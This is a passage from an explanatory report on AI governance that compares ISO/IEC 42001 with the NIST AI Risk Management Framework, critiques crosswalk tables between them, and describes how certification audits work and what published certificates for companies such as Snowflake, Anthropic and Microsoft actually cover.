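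ISO/IEC 42001 should also remain usable as technology changes. If the lender replaced its scoring model with a language model that reads bank statements, it would need a new risk assessment and probably different controls, but clauses 4 to 10 would still apply. A standard written around the old model's error rates might not cover the new one. Slovenia adopted the 2023 ISO text unchanged as a national standard in November 2025, after two years of rapid progress in AI. This shows that the wording has lasted, but it doesn't show whether organisations using the standard have kept up with new risks.

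Cost is another argument. If the lender already follows ISO/IEC 27001 to protect customer data, it can extend its procedures for controlling documents, auditing itself and reporting to top management to cover AI, instead of building a second set. The ISO/IEC rules also encourage combined audits against several standards. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations in logistics and healthcare adopted ISO/IEC 42001. These gains mainly benefit the organisations, and better customer trust does not mean their AI systems made fewer mistakes.

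Muhammad and colleagues criticise ISO/IEC 42001 because it has no technical classification of AI failures and no way to score the risk of a particular system. They propose their own method, with 29 groups of vulnerabilities based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. Without common categories, two lenders may record the same fault differently, one as "bad data" and the other as "model error", which makes it hard to compare their records or learn from both.

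The criticism is partly right, but Annex B mentions some specific problems, including drift (a change in data that makes a model less accurate) and data poisoning (an attacker tampering with the data a model learns from). Annex C lists the same seven general sources of risk as ISO/IEC 23894. However, these are examples, and an organisation can conform without considering each of them. A complete list inside the standard would soon be out of date, so a separate document that ISO could revise more often would probably work better.

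Surve and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that the standard's clauses are grouped by management activity rather than by technical component. In October 2023, for example, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi stopped, then started to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It had lost track of where the pedestrian was, its software chose an unsafe manoeuvre, and remote staff could not intervene in time. An auditor could record all three failures under the same clause on operation, although each needs a different fix.

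The lack of a performance level is a more serious limitation for outsiders, but it follows from the choice of a management system standard. ISO or a regulator would have to add a product standard to fix it. Industrial security already has both kinds of standard. ISO/IEC 27001 covers the organisation, while the IEC 62443 series covers system architecture and includes security levels and requirements for components. For credit scoring, Annex B refers to ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification that describes how to measure performance, but the lender still decides what level of performance is good enough.

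## What a crosswalk between the two shows

An organisation that has built an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 can use a crosswalk to look up how much of that work also counts towards the AI RMF. A crosswalk is a table that lists, for each element of one framework, the related elements of another. Microsoft made the crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST hosts it. It has a match for all 72 AI RMF subcategories, but whether a company that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore covered the whole AI RMF depends on what a match means.

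### How experts build a crosswalk

NIST has a method for making such tables. It is for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but NIST expects it to work for other subjects too. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, describe three steps:

1. Write down who will use the table and why, which kinds of elements it compares, and how exhaustive it will be.
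2. Choose a set of relations that a row may assert.
3. Compare the elements pair by pair and record the relation and the reason for it. Other experts should review a sample early on, which limits the effect of one person's bias.

The main relations are below, with what each would allow an organisation to conclude.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Does an organisation that meets A also meet B? |
|---|---|---|
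| Equal | A and B have the same content | Yes |
| Superset | A contains everything in B and more | Yes |
| Subset | B contains everything in A and more | Only in part |
| Intersects | A and B overlap, but each has content the other lacks | Only in part |
| Supports | A helps to achieve B, wholly or partly | Not necessarily |
| Related | Some relation exists | Nobody can tell from the table |

The relation can depend on how the expert compares the texts. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST provisions on managing identities and credentials that are almost identical, except that one covers "users" and the other "individuals". An expert comparing the wording would find that they only intersect, while one comparing the meaning would find them equal if both documents use these words for the same people. Without a recorded reason, a reader would not know which comparison the expert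 made.

The simplest kind of table, a "concept crosswalk", shows only that two elements are related. It is quick to make and useful as a first draft, but its users still have to read both documents to learn how the elements are related. You can reduce a detailed mapping to a concept crosswalk by deleting the descriptions of the relations, but adding them to a concept crosswalk requires comparing the documents again.

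Microsoft's table is of this simplest kind. It has one column of AI RMF subcategories and one of ISO clauses, with no relations, reasons or statement of purpose. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) is more detailed. It compares ISO/IEC 42001 with a different catalogue of controls and gives a relation for each row, including "no relationship" where nothing fits.

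### The main crosswalks and their gaps

NIST itself made the first crosswalk to an ISO/IEC standard. *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) came out as a draft on the same day as the AI RMF. INCITS/AI, the US mirror committee for SC 42, has since replaced it and made two others.

| ISO/IEC standard | Maker and date | AI RMF elements compared | Elements without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
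| 42001, AI management system | Microsoft, undated | 72 subcategories | None |
| 5338 and 5339, AI life cycle and applications | INCITS/AI, April 2024 | Mainly life-cycle stages and the seven characteristics | "Safe" and "privacy-enhanced" |
| 23894, AI risk guidance | INCITS/AI, August 2025 | The four functions | ISO clause 6.2, communication and consultation |
| 42005, impact assessment | INCITS/AI, August 2025 | 19 categories | Eight categories, including all of "manage" |

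NIST made crosswalks a priority in its roadmap for the AI RMF and named six ISO/IEC documents as examples. Three of these have crosswalks. The other three, on terminology, trustworthiness and the governance of AI by company boards, do not appear in NIST's list of crosswalks.

Blank rows are useful because they show where one text will not help with the other. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, hosted by NIST, has gaps in both directions. ISO/IEC 5339 includes controllability, predictability and dependability in its discussion of trustworthiness, but INCITS/AI found no counterparts for them among NIST's seven characteristics.

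A blank in a crosswalk reflects the judgement of the people who compiled it. In the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, which NIST also hosts, INCITS/AI found nothing in the AI RMF to match clause 6.2, on communication and consultation. Yet it matched clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, to the "govern" function, which includes a category on engaging with the people involved in or affected by AI. Another committee could reasonably have found a match for clause 6.2 there too.

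### Three rows of the ISO/IEC 42001 table

Microsoft's table has no blanks, so readers have to judge how close each match is. The three rows here range from a close match to a loose one.

#### Govern 2.1: roles and responsibilities

Under Govern 2.1, an organisation documents the roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks, and makes them clear throughout the organisation. Microsoft lists seven ISO items beside it. The closest is clause 5.3, which requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and communicate them internally. Control A.3.2 covers AI roles specifically, and clause 7.4 covers who communicates with whom, about what and when.

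The personal-loan company from the previous section could satisfy both the ISO requirement and Govern 2.1 with one page that names the head of risk, the employee who organises the monthly rereading of refusals, and the manager whom loan officers should tell if refusals look wrong. An ISO auditor would look for the directors' decision and ask a few employees whether they knew about it, and someone checking Govern 2.1 would do almost the same.

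A small remaining difference is that Govern 2.1 includes documentation, while Clause 5.3 does not itself require a written record, so the directors could announce the roles at a staff meeting. Some of the seven items also add little. Clause 9.1, on monitoring, for example, covers what to measure, how and when, but not who is responsible.

#### Measure 2.11: fairness

Under Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates the fairness and bias issues it identified under "map" and documents the results. Microsoft matches this to B.5.4 and B.5.5, the guidance on assessing impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The corresponding controls in Annex A require the organisation to assess and document "potential" impacts, and neither mentions fairness or bias.

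The lender could document a potential impact by writing in its impact assessment that the model might wrongly refuse older applicants more often, and describing what a refusal would mean for them. For Measure 2.11, the lender would have to find out whether the model treats older applicants worse.

It already has suitable data. In its test on 1,000 past borrowers, the model wrongly flagged 48 of the 900 who had repaid. If 150 of those 900 were over 60 and the model wrongly flagged 24 of them, the error rate would be 16 per cent for the older group and 3.2 per cent (24 of 750) for the younger one. Measure 2.11 calls for results of this kind.

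They would not complete the ISO side, because an impact assessment also has to cover other consequences, such as people turning to a more expensive lender. The two therefore intersect. The row would be more helpful if it also listed control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, under which an organisation would plan such a test.

#### Measure 2.6: safety

Measure 2.6 calls for showing that the system is safe, stays within the risk tolerance and can fail safely. Microsoft lists four corresponding ISO items: event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment.

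Physical harm makes this row easier to judge than a loan decision would. Suppose a company runs delivery robots on pavements and tolerates at most one collision with a person per 100,000 kilometres. It has evidence for all four ISO items:

- event logs from every trip;
- a monitoring plan that includes repairs and updates;
- documented braking tests, with criteria for when to use them;
- a risk assessment that it repeats every six months.

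In the first 200,000 kilometres the robots hit five people, or 2.5 per 100,000 kilometres. The logs contain all five collisions, the monitoring staff notice them, and the company concludes in its next risk assessment that the risk is too high. The company has done everything in the four items, but its records show that it does not meet Measure 2.6.

The company would need much stronger evidence to satisfy Measure 2.6. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the robots would have to travel about 300,000 kilometres without hitting anyone before the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below its limit. It would also have to show that a robot stops safely when mud covers its camera, and how quickly staff respond to a failure.

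The row omits the closest ISO provisions on risk tolerance, which are the risk criteria in clause 6.1.1 and the manager's acceptance of the remaining risk in clause 6.1.3. Adding them would improve the match, but a manager's approval doesn't demonstrate that the robots are safe. The ISO items support Measure 2.6 in the sense that the company could hardly demonstrate safety without logs and tests.

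### Checking the table against the published standard

Microsoft worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, dated 22 September 2023 and marked on its cover as subject to change without notice. ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December, but the table's heading still names the draft. Every clause number in the table also exists in the published text, so readers can still find the right places, but the wording there may have changed.

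Several entries contain slips:

- Clause 6.1.1 has its correct title, "General", in the row for Govern 1.3, but in the row for Map 1.5 it is called "Objective".
- B.2.2 is "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. The first title is correct. Guidance on customers is in B.10.4, so readers cannot tell which of the two Microsoft meant.
- B.3.2 appears in the row for Govern 3.2 as "Management review inputs", which is the title of clause 9.3.2. Its real subject, AI roles and responsibilities, fits that row better.
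- Govern 5.2 appears twice with identical wording. The first entry has five matches, and the second has one that is not among the five.

These problems are minor, and a careful reader can work around them. Some of the matches are more serious problems. Microsoft pairs Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets and metrics, with guidance on communicating incidents. It pairs Govern 1.7, on safely taking AI systems out of service, only with the control on operation and monitoring, which covers, at a minimum, monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Control A.4.6 mentions decommissioning, but only in connection with the staff who carry it out, and Microsoft does not include it in the Govern 1.7 row.

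Measure 3.3 matters more to outsiders because it covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal a system's outcomes. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 has a control that lets interested parties report adverse impacts, and Microsoft lists the guidance for it, though none of the controls behind the three items in this row includes an appeal. A refused loan applicant could use the ISO control to report a mistake to the lender, but it would not give them a right to a new decision.

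The table also leaves out clause 4.2 of the ISO standard, on the requirements of interested parties, and clause 8.1, which includes control over outside suppliers' services. An organisation that used the table to prepare for an ISO audit would have to find these duties elsewhere.

### NIST's listing terms and the price of ISO standards

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page states that listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses the resource it covers or that either text comprehensively covers the other. NIST staff review submissions before posting them, but only against the listing conditions. A crosswalk must reflect the AI RMF accurately and must not advertise a product or service. The conditions do not require accuracy about the other text, so a wrong ISO clause title does not violate them.

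The other resource must also be "freely available on the Internet for others to use without charge". ISO standards normally are not. A single-user copy of the Australian edition of ISO's management system standard, which is identical to the original, costs 242.18 Australian dollars, and only the table of contents is free. NIST nevertheless lists crosswalks to five current ISO/IEC standards.

NIST does not explain this on the page. It may have written the condition after accepting the first ISO crosswalks, or it may make an unwritten exception for consensus standards, which federal policy tells agencies to prefer. The wording clearly refers to the resource being compared with NIST's framework, though NIST could have meant that the crosswalk itself must be free, as all of them are.

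An exception for ISO standards would defeat the condition's sensible purpose. It would still be defensible, because many companies use these standards and leaving them out would make the list much less useful. Sales also help fund the standards bodies. But a concept crosswalk works only for readers who can open both texts. Someone without the ISO standard sees that Measure 2.6 is matched with "AI system verification and validation" and might assume that the system has to pass a test. The control requires the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures and to specify criteria for using them. A refused applicant or a small charity may not be able to afford the standard to check this, though a company easily can.

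To check all the ISO crosswalks, a reader would need all five standards, and also ISO 31000, because ISO/IEC 23894 is incomplete without it.

### From "related" to "equivalent"

A company might use Microsoft's table to argue as follows:

1. We conform to ISO/IEC 42001.
2. The table matches every AI RMF subcategory to some part of ISO/IEC 42001.
3. An organisation that fulfils the matched parts achieves the subcategory.
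4. Therefore we achieve every subcategory of the AI RMF.

The third premise is false. A match in a concept crosswalk means only that two elements are related. The company with the delivery robots fulfilled all the matched parts of Measure 2.6 without achieving the measure. The premise is nearly true for Govern 2.1, but a reader can learn this only by comparing the texts themselves.

The argument also depends on the company having adopted all the matched parts of ISO/IEC 42001, but a company can conform without doing so. Microsoft cites the guidance in Annex B, and an organisation may exclude the corresponding controls in Annex A if it justifies this. For 34 of the 72 subcategories, the table lists only Annex B items. Sometimes a compulsory clause partly covers the same topic, as clause 6.1.4 on impact assessment does for fairness. But if a company has justified excluding the control on external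 reporting, no other clause specifically requires it to let outsiders report harm. The company may also have left some AI systems outside the scope of its management system, as the lender did with its chatbot.

The AI RMF is voluntary and lets organisations choose their subcategories, so a company that works on 20 of them can truthfully say it uses the framework. This could be used to defend the conclusion, but it makes the claim so weak that the company needs neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor a crosswalk to support it.

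Achieving AI RMF outcomes does not establish conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 either. An organisation could achieve many of those outcomes without writing a statement of applicability or carrying out the internal audits that clause 9.2 requires, and an ISO auditor would record both omissions as nonconformities.

### Attempts at a common taxonomy

Some researchers have tried to replace pairwise tables with one set of controls for several frameworks. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), an early version from the software vendor Credo AI, proposes 42 controls. Each links to legal requirements and to some of about 50 risk scenarios. The paper tests the set by mapping it to Colorado's AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, according to Dhiman. Any mapping can go out of date in this way, and Microsoft's will need checking again when NIST finishes revising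 the AI RMF.

Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, give the most explicit method. They work on transport systems in which carmakers, roadside operators and cloud companies each hold part of the evidence. Their method has five phases:

1. They split ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act into 154 separate obligations.
2. They label each obligation by subject, type and the evidence it needs.
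3. They compare obligations and class each match as full or partial. Obligations found in only one framework become "extensions".
4. They merge related obligations into 12 controls and, where the sources conflict, keep the strictest version that an organisation can implement.
5. They assign documents and other records to each control.

The fourth phase addresses the false premise. For example, the EU's AI Act and the shared control on risk assessment both require risk management to be continuous throughout a system's life, so an organisation that fulfils the control should also satisfy ISO's periodic reviews. This works when obligations lie on a single scale, such as how often to assess risk. It works less well for Measure 2.6, because keeping logs and being safe do not lie on the same scale.

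Butt and colleagues calculate that an organisation would need 20 records instead of 37, a reduction of 45.9 per cent. The figure comes from their own catalogue and has not yet been confirmed at a transport company. They left out ten AI RMF subcategories, including some on stakeholder engagement, because they argue that these come before any control. They also wrote software that confirms that all 154 obligations link to at least one control, but it does not check whether the links are correct. They plan a better test, not yet carried out, in which several people would classify the same obligations independently to measure how often they agree.

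Dhiman is more sceptical of merging. He coded the principles, roles, risk concepts and evidence requirements in the same three frameworks, compared them, and arranged the results in five layers and eight subject areas. He argues that tables of matching controls hide differences in legal status, in what each framework governs and in its concept of risk. A system's category under EU law can differ from its measured risk, so his taxonomy records both. This is a sound precaution, though he has not tested the taxonomy in practice either.

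The differences between the results reflect their makers' choices. Butt and colleagues also have eight subject areas, but they give incidents a separate area and accountability none, while Dhiman has one for accountability and puts incidents under monitoring. Neither has a separate area for fairness.

### What a crosswalk is good for

The lender could still save a lot of work with Microsoft's table. For each subcategory, it could open the ISO records listed there and note whether they provide enough evidence, some or none, and why. For Govern 2.1, the page on roles would be enough. For Measure 2.11, the impact assessment would be a start, but the lender would still need to calculate error rates by age. For Measure 3.3, it would find that applicants can report mistakes but cannot appeal. After going through all 72 rows, it would have a list of the remaining work and would not have written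 any document twice.

The completed list would also be useful to others. A bank considering the lender's model could ask for the list, choose the two or three subcategories that matter most to its customers, and request the test results behind them. Microsoft's original table cannot serve this purpose because it is the same for every company and contains no evidence about any of them.

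## How certification works and what a certificate states

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, unlike a crosswalk, concerns one organisation, and outside auditors have examined at least some of the organisation's records. The certificate is usually a page or two long, so much of its value depends on work that most readers never see.

The rules for that work are mainly in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. The steps below follow its 2015 edition.

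### From application to renewal

Suppose the personal-loan company with the credit-scoring model wants a certificate because a bank that funds its loans has asked for one. It applies to a certification body and proposes a scope that again names the credit-scoring model and leaves out the website chatbot. The certification body must word the scope so that it doesn't mislead anyone. It then checks that it has suitable auditors, calculates how much time they need and agrees a price.

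The first audit, stage 1, is mostly a review of documents. The auditors read the lender's scope statement, AI policy, risk criteria, impact assessment and statement of applicability. They also ask whether the lender has carried out an internal audit and a management review. The directors have not yet held the management review, so the auditors tell the lender to arrange one before stage 2.

In stage 2 the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They usually visit the premises, but can do some of the work by video. They interview the head of risk, ask for records, and watch two loan officers reread refused applications.

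The auditors can't look at everything, so they take samples, such as the rereading records for three of the past 12 months, the files of 15 refused applicants and the training records of four employees. If two auditors spend three eight-hour days at the lender, they have 48 hours between them. If they spent all of it on Surve and colleagues' 159 questions, they would have about 18 minutes for each and no time for the controls in Annex A.

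Auditors grade each nonconformity they find as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. One loan officer's missing training record would probably be minor. If nobody had reread any refusals for eight months, the auditors would probably grade that as major, because the lender could not have known whether wrongful refusals exceeded its limit. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can add up to a major one. Grading involves judgement, and two auditors might well disagree if nobody had reread refusals for only two months.

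Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certification body must first verify that the lender has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the lender's plan for correcting it, so an organisation can be certified while it still has known minor faults. If the body can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage.

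The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. They check matters such as internal audits, complaints, changes and faults found at the previous audit, along with a selection of other areas. Before the certificate expires, they carry out a fuller audit to determine whether it can be renewed. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a service description from the Swiss certification body SQS, gives the same timetable.

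Certification bodies can also suspend or withdraw a certificate, for example if the client persistently fails to meet requirements or refuses an audit. They must have a procedure for handling complaints about certified clients, and may visit a client at short notice to investigate a complaint. A loan applicant who was refused and got no answer from the lender could therefore write to the lender's certification body. The body could investigate how the lender handles such cases, but could not grant the loan.

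### What a sample can miss

Sampling is a bigger problem for companies with many AI systems than for the lender, which has one model in its scope. Suppose an insurer uses 200 AI systems, 10 of which have a serious fault, and an auditor examines 10 systems chosen at random. The chance that the first one is sound is 190 in 200. If it is, the chance that the second is also sound is 189 in 199, and so on for all ten:

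190/200 × 189/199 × … × 181/191 ≈ 0.59

The auditor has a 59 per cent chance of examining none of the faulty systems. To reduce that to under 5 per cent, the auditor would have to examine 51 systems. If only one of the 200 had a fault, a sample of 10 would miss it 95 per cent of the time.

These figures apply only if the auditor recognises every fault in the systems examined. If the auditor has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each fault, the chance of finding none in the sample of 10 rises from 59 to about 77 per cent.

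Auditors are more likely to find a faulty system if they choose deliberately which systems to sample from. Suppose 40 of the insurer's systems make decisions about people, such as whether to pay a claim, and eight of the ten faulty systems are among them. If the auditor picks 10 at random from those 40, the chance of examining no faulty system falls to about 8 per cent. But the auditor usually relies on the insurer's own inventory and risk assessment to identify those 40, so a system missing from the inventory probably won't be sampled.

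In a management system audit, the auditor looks at individual systems mainly to see whether the insurer's procedures work, not to find every faulty system, so a sample can be enough. If the insurer never checks the quality of its data, the auditor will discover this from almost any ten systems. Sampling is much less reliable when staff follow a procedure for 190 systems and neglect it for ten, which is a likely pattern in a reasonably well-run company.

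ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires audit reports to include a warning that the auditors worked from samples. The client receives the report, but outsiders often see only the certificate.

### Who pays, and who checks the certification body

The lender pays the certification body for its audits, while the bank that asked for the certificate and the loan applicants pay nothing. ISO/IEC 17021-1 identifies income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality. Among other safeguards, it bars certification bodies from consulting on management systems, since they might otherwise audit their own advice. Schellman, a Florida-based firm that has certified several AI companies, describes another safeguard in its *ISO business policy*, an independent committee that oversees the impartiality of its certification work. Experience with older certification schemes is a better guide than such policies to how auditors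 behave when their clients pay them.

Accreditation bodies assess certification bodies by examining their procedures and staff and observing some of their audits. The certification body pays for this assessment, just as the organisation it audits pays for certification. The accreditation body for many US firms is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which belongs to ANSI, the secretariat of the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001.

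A certification firm is accredited only for particular standards. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman, for instance, names ISO/IEC 17021-1 as the basis and lists the management system standards the firm may certify against, including information security. The May 2022 list could not include ISO/IEC 42001, which did not yet exist. An accredited firm therefore needs a separate extension for AI, and a customer can check the schedule for one.

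The schedule also shows a British body accrediting an American firm. Accreditation works across borders because accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to recognise one another's work. BSI already had accreditation from the Dutch body, Raad voor Accreditatie, when UKAS accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2024) announced the Dutch accreditation in December 2024.

A firm without accreditation can also sell certificates, because ISO doesn't require a license to certify against its standards. Such a certificate may be based on a careful audit, but no accreditation body has checked the auditors' competence.

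### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires competent auditors for every kind of management system but does not specify what an auditor of AI needs to know. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for this knowledge, and accreditation bodies can use it as their criteria. Its final draft, ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), has separate clauses on generic and specific technical competence, and a clause on how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. It also covers the use of outside technical experts.

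BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), a description of the British edition, links the competence criteria to the newness of this certification market. Many auditors in this market probably come from information security. An auditor with that background would know how to check who can log in to a hospital's server, but might not notice that the hospital had tested its triage model on blood results that doctors don't have when patients arrive.

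A binding annex covers audit time. A second annex works through examples of the calculation, as iTeh Standards' overview, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), notes. A common method matters because certification bodies compete for clients, and the easiest way to offer a cheaper audit is to spend fewer days on it. An accreditation body can then ask why a certifier planned three days for a client when the calculation gives six.

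ISO/IEC 42006 also has clauses on certification documents and on how clients may refer to their certification, and it includes an optional model certificate. The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 already forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product or implying that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. The lender may write on its website that its AI management system for credit scoring is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but it may not call the scoring model itself "ISO-certified" or use the certificate to advertise the chatbot.

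ISO explains the purpose of the standard by saying that auditors "need specialised knowledge and clear rules" to certify that an organisation manages AI responsibly. National bodies voted on the final draft between February and April 2025, and ISO published the standard that July. Several large AI companies obtained their certificates before the standard was final, when accreditation bodies could consult drafts but auditors had no finished standard for their own competence.

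### What real certificates contain

Snowflake, a US company that stores and analyses data for other businesses, publishes its certificate. The document, Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), has two pages and contains the following information:

- Snowflake operates an AI management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001.
- The scope is limited to the management system supporting the "Snowflake AI Data Cloud Services".
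- Snowflake's roles within that scope are those of an AI developer and a provider of AI products and services.
- The controls are those in its statement of applicability, version 2025.1, dated 29 January 2025.
- The only location in scope is an office in Menlo Park, California.
- The certificate runs from 23 April 2025 to 22 April 2028, with the first surveillance audit due by 23 April 2026.

The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used, but the statement is not attached, so readers cannot tell which of the 38 controls in Annex A Snowflake left out. The certificate also omits the number of AI systems, the length of the audit, the sample sizes and any nonconformities. Its scope is further limited to certain roles. If Snowflake used another company's AI to screen job applicants, it would be acting as a user of AI, and the certificate would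 not seem to cover this.

Schellman states in the certificate's conditions that its audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" and that the certificate does not guarantee against security breaches. It also disclaims any warranty of "fitness for a particular purpose" and does not authorise Snowflake to label products or services based on the certificate. These legal precautions also describe the audit's limits fairly. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the automation software company Automation Anywhere, likewise relates only to the management system "as defined by the scope".

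A downloaded certificate can be out of date. Snowflake's gives an expiry date in 2028, but the copy from April 2025 doesn't show whether the company passed its surveillance audit a year later. Readers can look up a client's current status in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company name or certificate number.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it, with accreditation from ANAB. Anthropic (2025) called the certificate "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The announcement's headline refers to certification "for responsible AI", but Schellman certified only the AI management system, as the text below the headline correctly states.

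The announcement does not list the products the certificate covers or its expiry date. On the usual cycle, a certificate issued in January 2025 would last until January 2028, provided that Anthropic passes its yearly audits. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public registry entry from October 2025, shows that Anthropic lists the standard there. The entry gives no scope or expiry date, so it is weak evidence that the certificate is valid now.

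A help page by Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the developer API. For consumer products, including the free version of Claude, it links to a different page, so it leaves unclear whether the certificate covers the free version. The scope wording on the certificate, which is available through Anthropic's online Trust Center, would show whether it does.

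#### Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained certification in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. The certification did not cover Rekognition, its face-recognition service. AWS reported that the first surveillance audit, a year later, ended "with no findings". AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* name Schellman as the certification body and refer customers to the certificate for the current list of services.

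Microsoft used a different certification body, Mastermind. According to Microsoft (2025), the International Accreditation Service, a US body, accredits Mastermind. In March 2025, Mastermind certified the management system for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs. A separate Microsoft announcement covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Customers therefore have to check that the Microsoft product they are buying is within the scope of a certificate.

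Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit of Copilot recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement, for the second time in a row. The article calls this audit a "recertification", although a yearly audit within the usual three-year cycle would be a surveillance audit. A clean result could mean that Microsoft manages Copilot very well, or that the audit samples happened to miss its faults. Microsoft offers both the certificate and the audit report on its Service Trust Portal, so customers can investigate further than they can with most certificates.

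OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a July list of the audits and standards that apply to its products, does not include ISO/IEC 42001. ChatGPT Enterprise is covered by ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. These don't replace an audit of AI management, since a company can protect its customers' data while its model gives them harmful advice. The absence of a certificate doesn't show that OpenAI manages its AI badly, since a company may follow ISO/IEC 42001 without paying anyone to confirm it.

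### How many certificates exist

The ISO Survey, a yearly count of management system certificates, included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), published in October by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million certificates valid on 31 December 2025 across all the standards covered. ISO 9001, on quality, accounts for 1,611,729 of them. Global ACI's summary gives no separate figure for ISO/IEC 42001, so it cannot be used to estimate how widely companies have adopted that standard.

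Certification has become common in the neighbouring field of information security. Global STD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) reports 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in the 2024 survey. ISO/IEC 27001 has been available since 2005, while organisations have been able to seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001 only since the end of 2023.

The survey covers only certificates from accredited certification bodies. One company can hold several certificates, and one certificate can cover several sites. The survey's overall totals average about 1.6 sites per certificate. None of these figures shows how many AI systems are in scope, and a certificate for the lender's single model counts the same as one for the insurer's 200.

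### Claims to follow the AI RMF

The AI RMF sets no requirements and, as Dhiman notes, has no certification, so a company that says it follows the framework is making a self-declaration. Outsiders have only the company's word unless it publishes evidence or hires someone to examine the claim.

In the United States, a company might hire an accounting firm for an attestation, in which the firm reports on a statement the company has made. In one type, called an examination, the firm gives an opinion on whether the statement is correct in all important respects. In another, called "agreed-upon procedures", the firm does checks the company has accepted in advance and reports the findings without an overall opinion. A buyer who sees only the words "independently assessed" cannot tell which type was done.

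An examination requires criteria precise enough that another accounting firm would reach a similar conclusion. The AI RMF's subcategories are too open for this, so someone has to write more specific criteria. For Measure 2.11, on fairness, the lender might write, "Every quarter, we compare the model's error rates by age group and investigate any gap above five percentage points." The 12.8-point gap between older and younger borrowers in the lender's earlier test would have required an investigation.

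The accountants could check four quarters of calculations and confirm that the lender's statement is true. They would then attest that the lender compares error rates and investigates large gaps, but not that the model is fair, that five points is a reasonable limit or that the lender has achieved the AI RMF as a whole. If the lender had chosen a limit of 15 points, it could have received an equally favourable report without investigating anything.

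The period a report covers also matters. Cloud companies commonly obtain SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine controls over security and related subjects. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A report on the AI RMF could follow either model. A Type 1 report would confirm that the lender had a suitable procedure for comparing error rates, and a Type 2 report would also confirm that its staff had used it.

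A detailed report of this kind can give a buyer more information than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because it may contain the criteria, the tests and the results. But NIST has no scheme for accrediting people who examine claims about the AI RMF, and each client can use different criteria, so buyers will have trouble comparing two companies' reports. Companies also tend to share detailed reports only with customers who promise to keep them confidential. The bank that funds the lender could probably get a copy, but a refused applicant would see only what the lender put on its website.

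## Evidence from older certification schemes

ISO/IEC 42001 is still new, but researchers have had much longer to study two other management system standards, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on environmental management. A factory with an ISO 14001 certificate has procedures for controlling its pollution, and auditors have examined them, but the standard sets no limit on how much the factory may pollute. Studies of these schemes can show whether certified organisations get better results and whether auditors report what they find.

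### ISO 9001 and the selection problem

Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters with matched non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and average earnings grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

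These outcomes concern companies and their staff, so they don't show whether customers got better products. It is also hard to know how much of the difference the standard caused, because companies choose whether to adopt it. For example, the owner of a company about to close has little reason to pay for a certificate, so adopters would survive more often even if ISO 9001 had no effect.

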